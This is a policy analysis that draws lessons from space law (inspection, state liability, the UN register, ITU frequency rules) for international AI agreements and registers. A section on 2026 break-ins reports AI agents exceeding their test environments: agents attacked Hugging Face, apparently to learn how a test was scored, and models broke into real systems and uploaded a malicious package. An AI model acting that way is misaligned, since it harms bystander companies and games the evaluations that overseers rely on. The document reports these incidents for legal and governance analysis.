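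Some of this hardware does not exist yet. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart (2025) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could often compensate by giving inspectors more access to data centres. The draft treaty on superintelligence takes this approach. It would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used type of chip. That threshold is a tiny fraction of the computing power of a frontier data centre.

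More access makes Coe and Vaynman's problem worse. An inspector who can examine a training run may learn how to copy it, and one who can see everything in a government's data centre may learn about its codebreaking or war plans. Researchers hope to avoid this with sealed computers that repeat part of the training and report only whether it followed the rules, just as the plutonium detector showed only a pass or fail light. Even the plutonium detector, which had a simpler job, never entered service. The sealed computers would also have to satisfy a country that distrusted the maker of the chips inside them.

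### Reasons to doubt that it would work

The main doubt is whether the list of chips would be complete. Random checks would not catch a data centre that nobody has declared. Companies have already sold many chips without keeping track of them, and China is building its own chip industry, so records from American suppliers and their partners would not be enough. China would have to open its chip factories' records too. Inspectors might find a large secret site through its power supply, but smaller ones would be harder to find.

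Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined cheating, and that safeguards are necessary because governments could misuse a system that monitors so much computing. These are reasons to start the engineering before a treaty exists. PAXSAT shows that engineering alone is not enough, since its designers had a feasible plan but no agreement to verify.

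Inspectors would also need an exact definition of any compute limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that experts disagree about whether a limit should count only the compute used for initial training or also the compute used to improve the model later and to run it. Some experts want to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. Each revision could change which records inspectors needed and which runs were legal.

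Even perfect knowledge of a training run would not show whether the model was safe. The UK AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe, so an inspector could confirm that a developer had done the required tests and still not know what the model might do. A limit on compute is easier to verify, but compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

The question from 1967, how much harm one undetected violation could do, is harder to answer for AI agreements. If a secret training run produced a model slightly better than those already on sale, other countries could catch up, and imperfect verification would be good enough. If it produced a decisive military advantage or a system that its developers could not control, detection afterwards would be too late. Inspectors would then need to catch the run during those 29 days or stop the developer from assembling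 the chips.

### Verdict

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty was never tested. The schemes to inspect launches and satellites failed because the superpowers valued secrecy over certainty, and because PAXSAT had no treaty to verify. National technical means worked for counting missiles and tracking satellites, and they can also find large data centres. They cannot monitor training runs in the same way, because outsiders cannot see the activity itself. The 1967 ban could do without inspection while one violation meant little, but an AI agreement should not assume that a violation would matter as little. It will need inspectors or trusted devices inside data centres, and its drafters should decide what these may reveal before they set the limit on compute.

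## Making governments answer for private companies

Most of the data centres that AI inspectors would want to visit belong to companies, which do not sign treaties. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty deals with the same difficulty by making states bear "international responsibility" for national activities in space, including those of private companies. Private activities also need "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state (United Nations, 2002).

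Under general international law, a state answers for what private people do only in limited cases, for instance if it directed them or failed in a duty of its own, such as protecting a foreign embassy from a mob.

### The bargain behind Article VI

In July 1962 NASA launched Telstar, a communications satellite owned by the American telephone company AT&T. The Soviet Union, which had no private companies of that kind, wanted to ban all private activity in space, while the United States wanted businesses to be free to operate there. *Outer Space, Liability for Damage* (Pedrazzi, 2008) explains that Article VI was the compromise, allowing companies to operate in space but making their governments answer for them.

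The United States gave up little in this bargain at the time, because its government controlled the only American rockets that could reach orbit. The space lawyer von der Dunk, in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law*, adds that the drafters assumed governments would know more about space technology than any company they supervised. He doubts that this is still true, because large American space companies can hire so many of the best engineers. The assumption has never held in frontier AI, because companies built the leading models and employ most of the people who understand them.

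Lawyers disagree about how much responsibility a state accepts under Article VI. The prevailing view is that everything a company does in space counts as an act of its state. Pedrazzi has defended a minority view that the state answers only for its own failure to authorise and supervise, so it could escape responsibility by showing that it had done both properly. The treaty also does not define "national activities" or "the appropriate state". Most national laws cover launches from the country's territory as well as those by its citizens and companies abroad, so two states can be responsible for one satellite.

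### How companies came to need licences

A government that may have to pay for a company's accident has good reason to check the company first. According to von der Dunk, this is why more and more countries have passed space laws. All of these laws require private operators to get some form of permission, usually with safety conditions. Governments also want their money back if they have to compensate another country. American law therefore makes licensed operators accept liability and carry insurance, up to set limits.

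Some of the control that governments have over private space companies comes from laws other than Article VI. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses private American satellites, gets its power from a 1934 law against unlicensed radio transmitters. The FCC's *Satellite Licensing and Enforcement Involving Non-Governmental Entities* explains that an applicant submits its frequencies, its orbit and a plan for limiting debris, and that the FCC can make the plan a condition of the licence. In 2023 the television company DISH paid a $150,000 penalty because it had retired a satellite only 122 kilometres above its working orbit instead of the promised 300.

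In December 2017 the FCC refused to license four satellites that Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, wanted to launch. They were about 10 centimetres across, and American tracking equipment might not have been able to follow anything so small. Swarm launched them on an Indian government rocket the next month anyway. It admitted this only after the FCC had found out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Move fast and break things,’ satellite edition* (2018). Analysts thought Swarm might be the first American company to operate a satellite without FCC approval.

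Swarm agreed to pay $900,000 and follow a five-year compliance plan. FCC commissioner Michael O'Rielly thought the penalty was probably too small to deter anyone, but that the bad publicity would (*Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*). He also disclosed that his colleagues had rejected a lower figure that FCC staff had negotiated. Swarm survived, and SpaceX bought it in 2021.

Other businesses soon helped to enforce the rule. In December 2018, a launch broker, Spaceflight, sealed a customer's satellite inside its dispenser because the customer could not show it had the right licence. The satellite went into space but was never released. Cloud companies are in a similar position, since AI developers without their own data centres have to rent chips from them. Governments could require cloud companies to ask to see a developer's licence before renting out enough chips for a frontier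 training run.

### What the Liability Convention adds

Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes launching states liable for damage, and the 1972 Liability Convention sets out the rules for that liability. When a satellite has several launching states, a victim can claim the full amount from any of them. For example, if Brazil buys a launch on an Indian rocket from India, the victim can claim from either country.

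The launching state's liability is "absolute" for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight. The victim has to show only that the object caused the damage, not that anyone was careless. For damage to another country's satellite in space, the launching state pays only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. Von der Dunk explains the difference mainly by technical ability, because people on the ground may lack the means to work out what went wrong, while two satellite operators are roughly equal.

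The victim's government presents the claim through diplomats, normally within a year of the damage. If a further year of negotiation fails, either side can demand a three-member claims commission. Each side chooses one member, and the two sides jointly choose the chair. The commission's decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to that, and is otherwise a recommendation. No state has ever asked for a commission.

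### A reactor in Canada and a collision over Siberia

Cosmos 954, a Soviet military satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978. The Soviet Union had given Canada no warning and took months to answer questions about the reactor. Canadian teams searched for fragments until October. All but two of those they recovered were radioactive, some lethally.

The search and clean-up cost almost C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, according to the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). The McGill Law Journal article *After the Fall* explains that the government left out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway. Since nobody had been hurt and no building had been hit, Canada argued that radioactive debris had made the land unfit for use and that this amounted to property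 damage.

In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and a little over a fifth of the total cost, without admitting liability. This is the only claim a state has presented under the convention. It was a modest success, because a superpower paid a member of the opposing alliance during the Cold War. But Canada had an easy case, because one fragment had Cyrillic lettering and Soviet officials admitted that the satellite was theirs. Because the satellite was military, the case did not test whether a government would pay for a private company's accident.

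The next big accident involved a private company's satellite. On 10 February 2009, Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, hit Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian military satellite, at an altitude of 790 kilometres. NASA's *Consequences of the Collision of Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251* (2009) calls it the first accidental high-speed collision of two intact satellites.

Russia blamed Iridium for not moving out of the way, since Cosmos 2251 was dead and couldn't manoeuvre, and said it had no legal duty to dispose of the satellite. Iridium replied that it had no duty to avoid a collision, even one it knew about. The Space Review's *Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 three years later* explains that neither side had good enough tracking data to show that the other was at fault. There was also no agreed meaning of fault in orbit, since the convention does not define it. Neither country made a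 claim, but they started talks on avoiding further collisions, and the US military began sharing orbital data with Russia under an arrangement already in preparation.

### Who launches a model?

A rocket takes off once, from one place, but an AI model can be trained, published and run in different countries. Suppose a Canadian company trains a model in Canada and publishes the weights on an American website, someone in Brazil downloads and runs them, and the model damages a company's computers in Japan. Canada, the United States or Brazil could be the "launching state", depending on what counts as the launch.

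| What counts as the launch | Who answers to Japan | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Canada | Canada would answer for every copy, even ones that strangers had retrained |
| Hosting the weights | United States | A website that hosts very many models can't test them all |
| Running the model | Brazil | Brazil may know nothing about the model or the person running it |

Drafters could make all three liable and let Japan choose which to claim from, as the Liability Convention does for joint launches. Japan would probably claim from the richest, and the three could share the cost among themselves. But governments would have good reason to stop their companies from publishing weights, because they would be liable for harm done by anyone who downloaded them. The state that registers a satellite keeps legal control over it in space, whereas no government can control every copy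 of a model once the copies are on other people's computers.

The problem is much smaller when a developer keeps the weights and runs the model itself. The developer's state is then the obvious one to hold responsible, along with the state hosting the data centre if it is abroad.

### The 2026 break-ins under space rules

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic reported four cases involving its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected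 them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. The Indian Express reported that Google's model had hacked three companies in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

Hugging Face would have no claim under the space rules, because it is an American company and the Liability Convention excludes damage to the launching state's own nationals. The dispute would go to American courts instead. California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

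Now suppose that an American developer's model, under test in the United States, had broken into a German company instead.

| Question | Space rule | Result for the German company |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The state whose national activity it was | The United States, even if no official knew about the test |
| Must anyone prove fault? | Only for damage in space | Probably not, if the company was a bystander |
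| What counts as damage? | Death, injury, and loss of or damage to property | Wiped servers probably count, but copied files may not |
| Who makes the claim? | The victim's government, through diplomats | Germany |
| Who decides if talks fail? | A commission, whose award may be only a recommendation | The United States could decline to pay |
| Who bears the cost in the end? | National law decides | The developer, if American law lets the government recover the money |

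The choice between absolute and fault-based liability would matter most. A hospital whose records are scrambled by an AI agent is much like a farmer hit by a falling satellite, since it took no part in the test and can't examine the model. A rival AI developer is more like another satellite operator. If fault were necessary, a mistake like Anthropic's with the internet connection would be useful evidence, but Germany would still need a standard to judge it by, and governments have not agreed on how carefully a developer must isolate a model under test. Germany and the United States could therefore fail to settle the question of fault, as Russia and Iridium did after their satellites collided.

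The German company's losses also might not count as damage under the Liability Convention. Its drafters were thinking of things falling on people and property, and lawyers still debate whether it covers harm without physical contact, such as harm from radio waves. The company's best claim would be for clean-up costs. The UN General Assembly's 1992 principles on nuclear-powered satellites confirm that compensation includes the costs of search, recovery and clean-up. By analogy, the company could recover what it paid for outside investigators and new servers. If Germany followed Canada's example, it would leave the salaries of permanent staff out of the claim. The value of stolen trade secrets, which might be the largest loss, would be the hardest to claim.

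One of Anthropic's models also uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. If people in 30 countries had installed it, each of their governments might have had a claim.

Liability could also make such incidents harder to discover. A satellite that falls on Canada leaves fragments, but a company may never notice a careful intruder in its network. Anthropic published its own four cases, but a developer that expected a government to bill it for each one would have a reason to keep quiet. A liability rule would therefore need to require developers to report incidents and set penalties for concealment well above the cost of the damage.

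### What the American government supervises

A treaty modelled on Article VI would require the United States to authorise its AI developers and supervise them continually. Current US policy is the voluntary early access to new models mentioned earlier, which Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 limits to models with advanced cyber abilities. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Congress could still create such a requirement.

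The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That helps somewhat against criminals but is poorly suited to the 2026 break-ins, because the main American computer crime law generally requires intent and nobody at the developers seems to have intended the attacks.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers stay out or the review is too short to find the risks. Tanner and colleagues add that the order does not specify what officials should evaluate during the 30 days of early access, beyond whether the scheme covers the model. A review before release might not have prevented the break-ins, because they happened during tests. A space licence covers the whole life of a satellite, and an AI equivalent would have to cover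 testing and internal use.

American practice is stricter than the order suggests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September the White House issued another order and an accord with industry, and that the vice president again said he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Two weeks later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the administration's arrangements a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

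The United States therefore has the power to stop a model, and has used it. But a secret framework can't reassure China or Germany that American developers are supervised, and providing that reassurance was much of the purpose of Article VI. The FCC, by contrast, publishes its rules and announced its settlement with Swarm.

### Treating hackers like satellites

Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, wants to apply the space rules to cyber operations. In the Lieber Institute's *Time to Treat Hackers Like Satellites* (2025), he complains that governments let criminal gangs and patriotic hackers work from their territory and then deny any connection to them. Under his proposal, a state would be responsible for harmful operations launched from its territory, whoever carried them out. Victims would not have to prove that the government ordered the operation.

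White admits that the space rules are less clear-cut than they look. He cites the Cosmos 954 and Iridium cases to show how hard it can be to prove cause and fault. He also notes that the Woomera Manual, a guide to the law of military space operations, is more cautious than he is about holding states responsible for private actors.

A more basic objection is that a rocket's launch site is easy to identify, while a hacker in one country can attack through hijacked computers in several others. A rule based on territory could make the Netherlands pay because a Russian gang had rented a Dutch server. White partly avoids this by asking whether the state authorised, supervised or made real efforts to prevent the activity. That test is close to due diligence, the duty of care he says his proposal would make unnecessary, and it is weaker than the prevailing reading of Article VI. States that took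 the stronger rule seriously might monitor their citizens' internet use much more closely.

The proposal is better suited to regulating frontier developers than hackers. A developer has a known address and usually keeps records of what its models do, and its government can inspect the premises and the records.

### The case for private governance

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that a government regulator could keep up with AI development. He estimates that a capability that is expensive today costs about a tenth as much within roughly a year, and that developers update their models almost weekly. He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over what customers do with their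 models. The certifying bodies might compete by requiring less of developers, so Ball includes safeguards against this.

Ball also argues for overseeing companies as a whole instead of individual models. This approach fits the 2026 break-ins well, because the failures were partly in how developers ran their tests. The legal protection he proposes would not have covered those cases, since no customer was misusing anything.

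A state could use private certifiers and still comply with a rule like Article VI, which leaves the method of supervision open. But it could not make certification optional, because Article VI requires authorisation for every private operator. Certified developers' protection from lawsuits would also cause problems if states were liable to one another. If a customer used a certified American model to attack a German hospital, Germany could claim compensation from the United States, which might be unable to recover the money from the developer, leaving American taxpayers to pay. Drafters could avoid this by excluding foreign governments' claims from the protection, or by requiring certified developers to carry insurance.

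### Verdict

Licensing under Article VI worked, and it would also work for frontier developers, because they are few and depend on chips and data centres that governments can find, but not for people who download published weights. The rule that a state pays for its companies' accidents was never tested, because the only successful claim concerned a government satellite. The claims commission was never tested either. Absolute liability worked in that one case because the fragments showed whose satellite had fallen, but AI incidents often leave no such evidence. Fault-based liability failed in 2009 because there was no agreed standard of care. An AI treaty should therefore set that standard before the first serious accident, require developers to report incidents, and make a tribunal's awards binding.

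## Setting up an international register

A victim can claim compensation for a satellite accident only after finding out whose satellite it was. The UN has kept a public register of space objects since 1962, partly to help identify the owner. In *Critical issues related to registration of space objects*, Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell (2018) describe transparency as the main purpose of the registration treaty, since states that can identify one another's satellites can apply the rest of space law to them.

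### How the register works

In December 1961 the General Assembly asked states to report their launches promptly, and asked the Secretary-General to keep a public list. The United States and the Soviet Union sent their first reports in March 1962, the month in which COPUOS gave up voting. Reporting was voluntary, and the resolution did not specify what a report should contain. The Registration Convention, which opened for signature in 1975 and came into force in 1976, made it a duty. Each party keeps a national register and gives the UN these details of every object:

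- the launching state or states;
- a designator, meaning a name or registration number;
- the date and place of launch;
- the basic orbit: its highest and lowest points, its tilt to the equator and the time one lap takes;
- the object's general function.

Parties must send the details "as soon as practicable". The convention sets no deadline for entries and no penalty for leaving one out. UNOOSA publishes what governments send but has no power to investigate them.

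States outside the convention can use the voluntary list. Kenya, Monaco, the Philippines and Thailand listed their most recent satellites there, according to UNOOSA's *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023), a study based on answers from 46 states and the European Space Agency.

Registration also settles whose law applies. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that has an object on its register keeps jurisdiction and control over the object and anyone aboard while it is in space. No state has territory in orbit, so registration does roughly what a flag does for a ship on the high seas. If an object has several launching states, they agree on which one will register it.

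Only a launching state can register an object, and governments disagree about which states qualify. NSS-6 and NSS-7, two communications satellites that a Dutch company launched from French Guiana in 2002, stayed off the register for years. The Dutch government did not think a private company's purchase of a launch made the Netherlands a launching state, and France did not register foreign customers' satellites. Intelsat's satellites had a similar problem. According to McDowell's *Complications*, the United States registered them until 1981 because Intelsat had its headquarters there, and then stopped.

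### How well states have complied

In *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations*, Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who keeps his own catalogue of launches, found that 93.8 per cent of the 7,575 satellites and other payloads launched by the end of 2016 were on the register. By late 2023, according to UNOOSA, the share was about 92 per cent, or 15,550 of almost 17,000. It has since fallen to about 85 per cent, according to UNOOSA's web page *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, which has updates to February 2026.

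Late registration probably explains part of the fall. *Representing and querying space object registration data using graph databases* finds that the median delay between launch and registration ranged from 83 to 342 days among countries with more than 100 registered satellites. When launches increase quickly, more satellites are waiting to be registered, even if no government has become slower. States registered almost as many objects in the first three months of 2026 as in all of 2025, which suggests a large backlog. But the paper also finds that compliance has declined over time, and that it varied between 70 and 90 per cent over a decade.

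These figures are still better than the register's reputation suggests. An older SpaceNews article, *Ignoring U.N. Space Registry*, claimed that few governments "appear to care a fig" about the convention. McDowell's count shows that this was an exaggeration, although he at one point found almost 10 per cent of American payloads launched since 1980 missing from the register.

Most military satellites are on the register, but their entries reveal very little. The Soviet Union usually listed its Cosmos spy satellites as investigating the upper atmosphere and outer space. The United States has used a stock phrase about practical applications such as weather and communications. Koskina (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and International Space Law*, adds that states may have deliberately left some military objects off the register, or not declared them as military. Russia's recent decision to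 stop reporting such satellites will leave more of them unregistered.

### How omissions come to light

The US military publishes the orbits of most objects it tracks with radar and telescopes. It leaves out its own secret satellites, but hobbyists find many of those with cameras and binoculars and publish their orbits. Anyone can compare these catalogues with the UN register. UNOOSA created an online index in 2001 for looking up which objects are unregistered, but said in a February 2026 notice that the index was offline because of changes to the office's computer systems.

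Publishing the gaps seems to have helped. After the first edition of McDowell's list, Canada and France registered all their unregistered satellites, and Spain and South Korea then registered theirs. These governments had probably just neglected the paperwork, so their response is weaker evidence of how states with something to hide would react.

Tracking can also miss objects. In 2019 the US Air Force announced that its uncrewed X-37B spaceplane had released small satellites during a secret mission. The satellites were in neither the public American catalogue nor the UN register. McDowell spotted the omission because of the Air Force's announcement.

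States have mostly been honest in reporting when and where an object was launched and what orbit it entered, which outsiders can usually confirm. Even when tracking already supplies these facts, registration is useful because a government that registers a satellite accepts jurisdiction over it. A satellite's purpose is harder for outsiders to confirm, and governments describe it in stock phrases. Where outsiders can't check, a register contains whatever governments choose to disclose.

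### What AI developers already have to report

No international register of AI models exists. National and regional rules differ in what triggers a report and in how much the public sees.

| Place | Trigger | What the developer must do | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks | A list of models that pose a systemic risk |
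| China | Offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion | Pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator | A list of services and their providers |
| California | Releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on the model | The developer's report |

The EU's two-week period starts when the developer knows that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. China's regulator had listed 302 services by the end of 2024. California also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. New York passed a similar law in 2025 with a 72-hour limit.

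The US government briefly had something closer to a register of training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, including planned ones, along with the location of large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Secret government uses are as hard to find in these lists as in the space register. The EU's AI Act does not cover military AI, and the public will not see the policing and border control entries in its database of high-risk systems. The lists can also omit models that a company uses only internally, since China's filing rules exempt them and California requires a public report only when a model is released.

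### Data centres, chips or training runs

Proposals for wider AI registers differ in what they would list. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, discussed in the section on verification, suggests an international register of advanced chips, to which makers and resellers would report each transfer. The draft treaty on superintelligence would track computing clusters, including quite small ones. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and two co-authors argued in 2023 that governments should start with national registers of large models.

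Experience with registering space objects suggests starting with large data centres. Outsiders can find these, and the research group Epoch AI already publishes estimates of their capacity, much as McDowell publishes a list of launches. If a government left a site out of the register, others could use this evidence to ask about it. Chips are small and easy to resell, so a chip register would need the makers' sales records. If a training run were missing from a register, nobody outside the company would know.

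A register of data centres would record things that other governments can often see anyway, but it would be useful for identifying each site's owner, the state responsible for it and an emergency contact. UNOOSA asks governments for a contact person for the space register, and 55 had given one by 2023. UNOOSA's study lists China, Russia and North Korea among them, but not the United States. A company that finds an AI agent in its network would need such a contact much more urgently than most satellite operators.

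### A register entry for a training run

Suppose that an American developer trains a model in Texas for 87 days, or about 7.5 million seconds, on the 100,000 chips of the earlier example, which together perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second. The total is:

4 × 10^19 × 7.5 million = 3 × 10^26 FLOP

An entry could follow the space register field by field.

| Field in the space register | Entry for the training run | What an outsider could confirm |
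|---|---|---|
| Launching state | United States | Yes, from the company's address and the site |
| Designator | US-2027-014, with a digital fingerprint of the finished weights | The fingerprint, but only with a copy of the weights |
| Date and place of launch | 1 February to 29 April 2027, western Texas | The place, but not the dates |
| Basic orbit | 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips | The rough number of chips and an upper limit on compute |
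| General function | General-purpose model for software and research | Only by testing the model after its release |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights. An investigator who found a stolen copy could use the fingerprint to match it to its entry in the register, without the developer having to publish the model. The fingerprint would not identify a copy that someone had retrained, because changing even one weight would produce a different code.

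Regulators would care most about the compute figure, which a developer could easily understate. A company that trained a model for 87 days could declare a run of 10^26 FLOP that took 29 days and say that the chips spent the other 58 answering customers' questions. Regulators could detect the false declaration only by checking the chips' records.

The entry would also have to be filed much sooner than most satellite registrations. An entry filed three months after launch is still useful for a satellite, which may stay in orbit for years. With the shortest median delay for satellites, 83 days, an entry for this run would be filed only four days before training ended. An AI register should therefore require an entry before training starts and an update when it finishes.

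Developers would also need to update their entries. According to UNOOSA's guidance, the UN's template for registering satellites has a separate part for reporting a change of supervision. An AI register would need something similar for a developer that sells a model or publishes its weights. Once the weights were published, an entry could record where the model came from but not who was using it.

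### AI data centres in orbit

Some AI hardware is already in space, where the Outer Space Treaty and the UN register apply to it. In December 2025 the American start-up Starcloud trained a small language model on one Nvidia H100 aboard a 60-kilogram satellite, according to Introl's *Orbital Data Centers*. Orbit is attractive mainly because solar panels there get almost constant sunlight. The National Security Data and Policy Institute's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) argues that orbital data centres are unlikely to match the cost of those on the ground soon, but that their military value may justify the expense. Orbital data centres could, for instance, analyse images in orbit instead of sending all the data down.

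Companies have announced far more satellites than they have launched. NewSpace Index's *Space Data Center Constellations* (2026) gives the position on 31 July 2026:

| Project | Satellites launched | Satellites planned |
|---|---|---|
| ADA Space (China) | 12 | 2,800 |
| Starcloud (United States) | 1 | 88,000 |
| Blue Origin (United States) | 0 | 51,600 |
| SpaceX (United States) | 0 | 1,000,000 |

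ADA Space is building its Three-Body Computing Constellation with Zhejiang Laboratory, and launched the first satellites in May 2025. China's main state space contractor also plans gigawatt-scale computing facilities in space, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

SpaceX applied to the FCC on 30 January 2026 for permission to operate up to a million satellites, and the FCC agreed on 25 November. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that the company must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. This schedule is lenient, since the FCC normally expects half of a system within six years and all of it within nine. SpaceX asked for an exemption from those deadlines in its *Waiver Requests*.

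The system, called Starmind, would overwhelm the current satellite registration process. States would need almost 380 years to register a million objects at the 2025 rate, so governments and UNOOSA would have to automate the work. The Secure World Foundation's *SWF Filing* (2026) urged the FCC to approve the system in stages. It put the number of active satellites in low orbits at slightly under 15,000, and calculated that even if SpaceX safely disposed of 99 per cent of a million satellites, 10,000 failed ones would remain.

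The satellites should at least be easy to track, because each would be 70 to 75 metres in size (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). An observer could estimate the area of the solar panels, and from that the most power the chips could use. Observers would learn less from the satellites' communications, because Starmind would rely mainly on lasers, which are much harder to intercept than radio.

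### Who has jurisdiction over a computer in orbit

The United States would have jurisdiction over Starmind once it registered the satellites. SpaceX expects customers around the world, including governments. If a French company trained a model on Starmind, American law would apply to the hardware, and the EU's AI Act would still apply to the model if the company sold it in Europe.

Selling a satellite would not transfer it to another country's jurisdiction the way exporting chips does. If SpaceX sold part of Starmind to a company in the United Arab Emirates after launch, the United States would keep jurisdiction under Article VIII and could still be liable for accidents. The Emirates could not take over the registration, because it would not have been a launching state. The two governments could agree that the Emirates would supervise the satellites, and they could report that agreement to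 the UN.

A developer might try to escape regulation by setting up in a country with weak rules and having that country register its satellites, as shipowners do with flags of convenience. But if the developer launched from American territory, the United States would also be a launching state, so it too would have a reason to check the payload.

A state can have jurisdiction over an orbital data centre without supervising its computing. The FCC licenses Starmind's radios, which would be only a backup for its lasers. The commission said that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its powers. The Secure World Foundation noted that no existing American licence clearly covers the operation of orbital data centres. A 2025 executive order told the Department of Commerce to design a process for space activities that existing rules do not clearly cover, which could include orbital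 data centres. Until an agency supervises the computing, the United States will struggle to show that it is giving Starmind the "continuing supervision" that Article VI requires.

Frontier training in orbit is probably some way off. The Three-Body satellites exchange data through laser links of 100 gigabits per second, according to China in Space's *China's Space Enterprises Quietly Lead in-Space AI Compute Capabilities*. A single H100 in a ground-based data centre often has a connection four times as fast, and large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Answering users' questions is easier to spread across satellites. An AI treaty should still count linked satellites as one data centre. Otherwise, a developer could connect thousands of satellites that each fall below the draft superintelligence treaty's threshold of 16 H100s.

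### Verdict

The space register worked for facts that outsiders could check, and the same approach would suit large AI data centres, which are also hard to hide. It would not suit training runs, because outsiders cannot see a run that a developer leaves out. States gave vague answers about military satellites in the register's "general function" field, and a similar field for AI models would probably get equally vague ones. Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty already applies to AI hardware in orbit, but no dispute has tested this. Governments could start with a register of large data centres that lists an owner, a responsible state and an emergency contact for each. They could add training runs once inspectors can check the entries.

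## Dividing scarce resources between early and late arrivals

An entry in the ITU's master register of frequencies, unlike one in the UN's register of space objects, gives a satellite an advantage over others, because operators that file later must avoid interfering with it. Governments therefore have a reason to file early, and countries that came late to space have complained about this since the 1970s.

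### How an operator gains a protected frequency

Only governments can file with the ITU, so a company starts by applying to its own. The ITU's account of the procedure, which includes changes made in 2015, describes what happens next:

1. The government sends in its filing. ITU staff have four months to work out whose systems it might affect and publish it, but a backlog meant that they were still missing the limit in November 2025, according to the ITU's records.
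2. Other governments have four months to object, with technical data to support the objection. In many cases, the ITU treats a government that doesn't reply as unaffected.
3. The governments concerned negotiate. The newcomer might agree to use less power, aim its beam elsewhere or move its satellite.
4. The government sends the final details, at most three years before service starts. If they comply with the rules, ITU staff enter them in the master register.
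5. The operator has to bring the frequencies into use within seven years of the filing. A geostationary satellite counts only if it stays in position for 90 days in a row.

The earlier filer has the stronger position because the newcomer needs its agreement. To help newcomers, the rules require both sides to make every effort to find a solution. Under certain conditions, the ITU can also register a system that lacks some of the agreements it needs.

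This "first come, first served" system gives frequencies to operators that are ready to use them and reserves none for countries that aren't. The shortage was most obvious in the geostationary orbit, about 35,800 kilometres above the equator. A satellite there circles the Earth once a day, so a fixed dish on the ground can stay pointed at it. Satellites that serve the same region on the same frequencies usually need to be about two degrees apart, which leaves about 180 positions in the whole orbit and far fewer with a good view of any one country.

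### The Bogotá Declaration and the plans of the 1980s

In December 1976 Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya and several other equatorial countries declared in Bogotá that the parts of the geostationary orbit above them were their territory. They argued that the orbit depends on the Earth's gravity and is therefore a natural resource of the countries below it, not part of outer space. They also pointed out that the Outer Space Treaty doesn't define where space begins.

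Other countries rejected the claim. The Outer Space Treaty bans national claims in space, and hardly anyone thought space could begin above 35,800 kilometres. Colombia's 1991 constitution still lists its segment of the orbit as part of the country, but satellite operators don't ask Colombia's permission to use it.

The equatorial countries did better at the ITU, where every member has a vote and many developing countries shared their worry about arriving late. The ITU's constitution now requires members to consider developing countries' needs and "the geographical situation of particular countries". At conferences in 1985 and 1988, governments agreed on a plan that reserved at least one geostationary position for every member state, with frequencies to cover its territory. A separate plan for television satellites, begun in 1977, generally gives 10 channels to each country in Europe, Africa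 and the Middle East, and 12 to each country in Asia and the Pacific.

A country can take up its reservation whenever it likes, but many never have, because a large communications satellite can cost well over $100 million and a small country rarely has enough customers to pay for one. Reserving capacity removed one obstacle for latecomers, but not the larger obstacle of money. Some countries now prefer to share. According to the ITU's minutes, Angola asked it in 2025, on behalf of 16 southern African states, to accept eight filings under a special procedure for such reserved bands.

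### Tonga and the paper satellites

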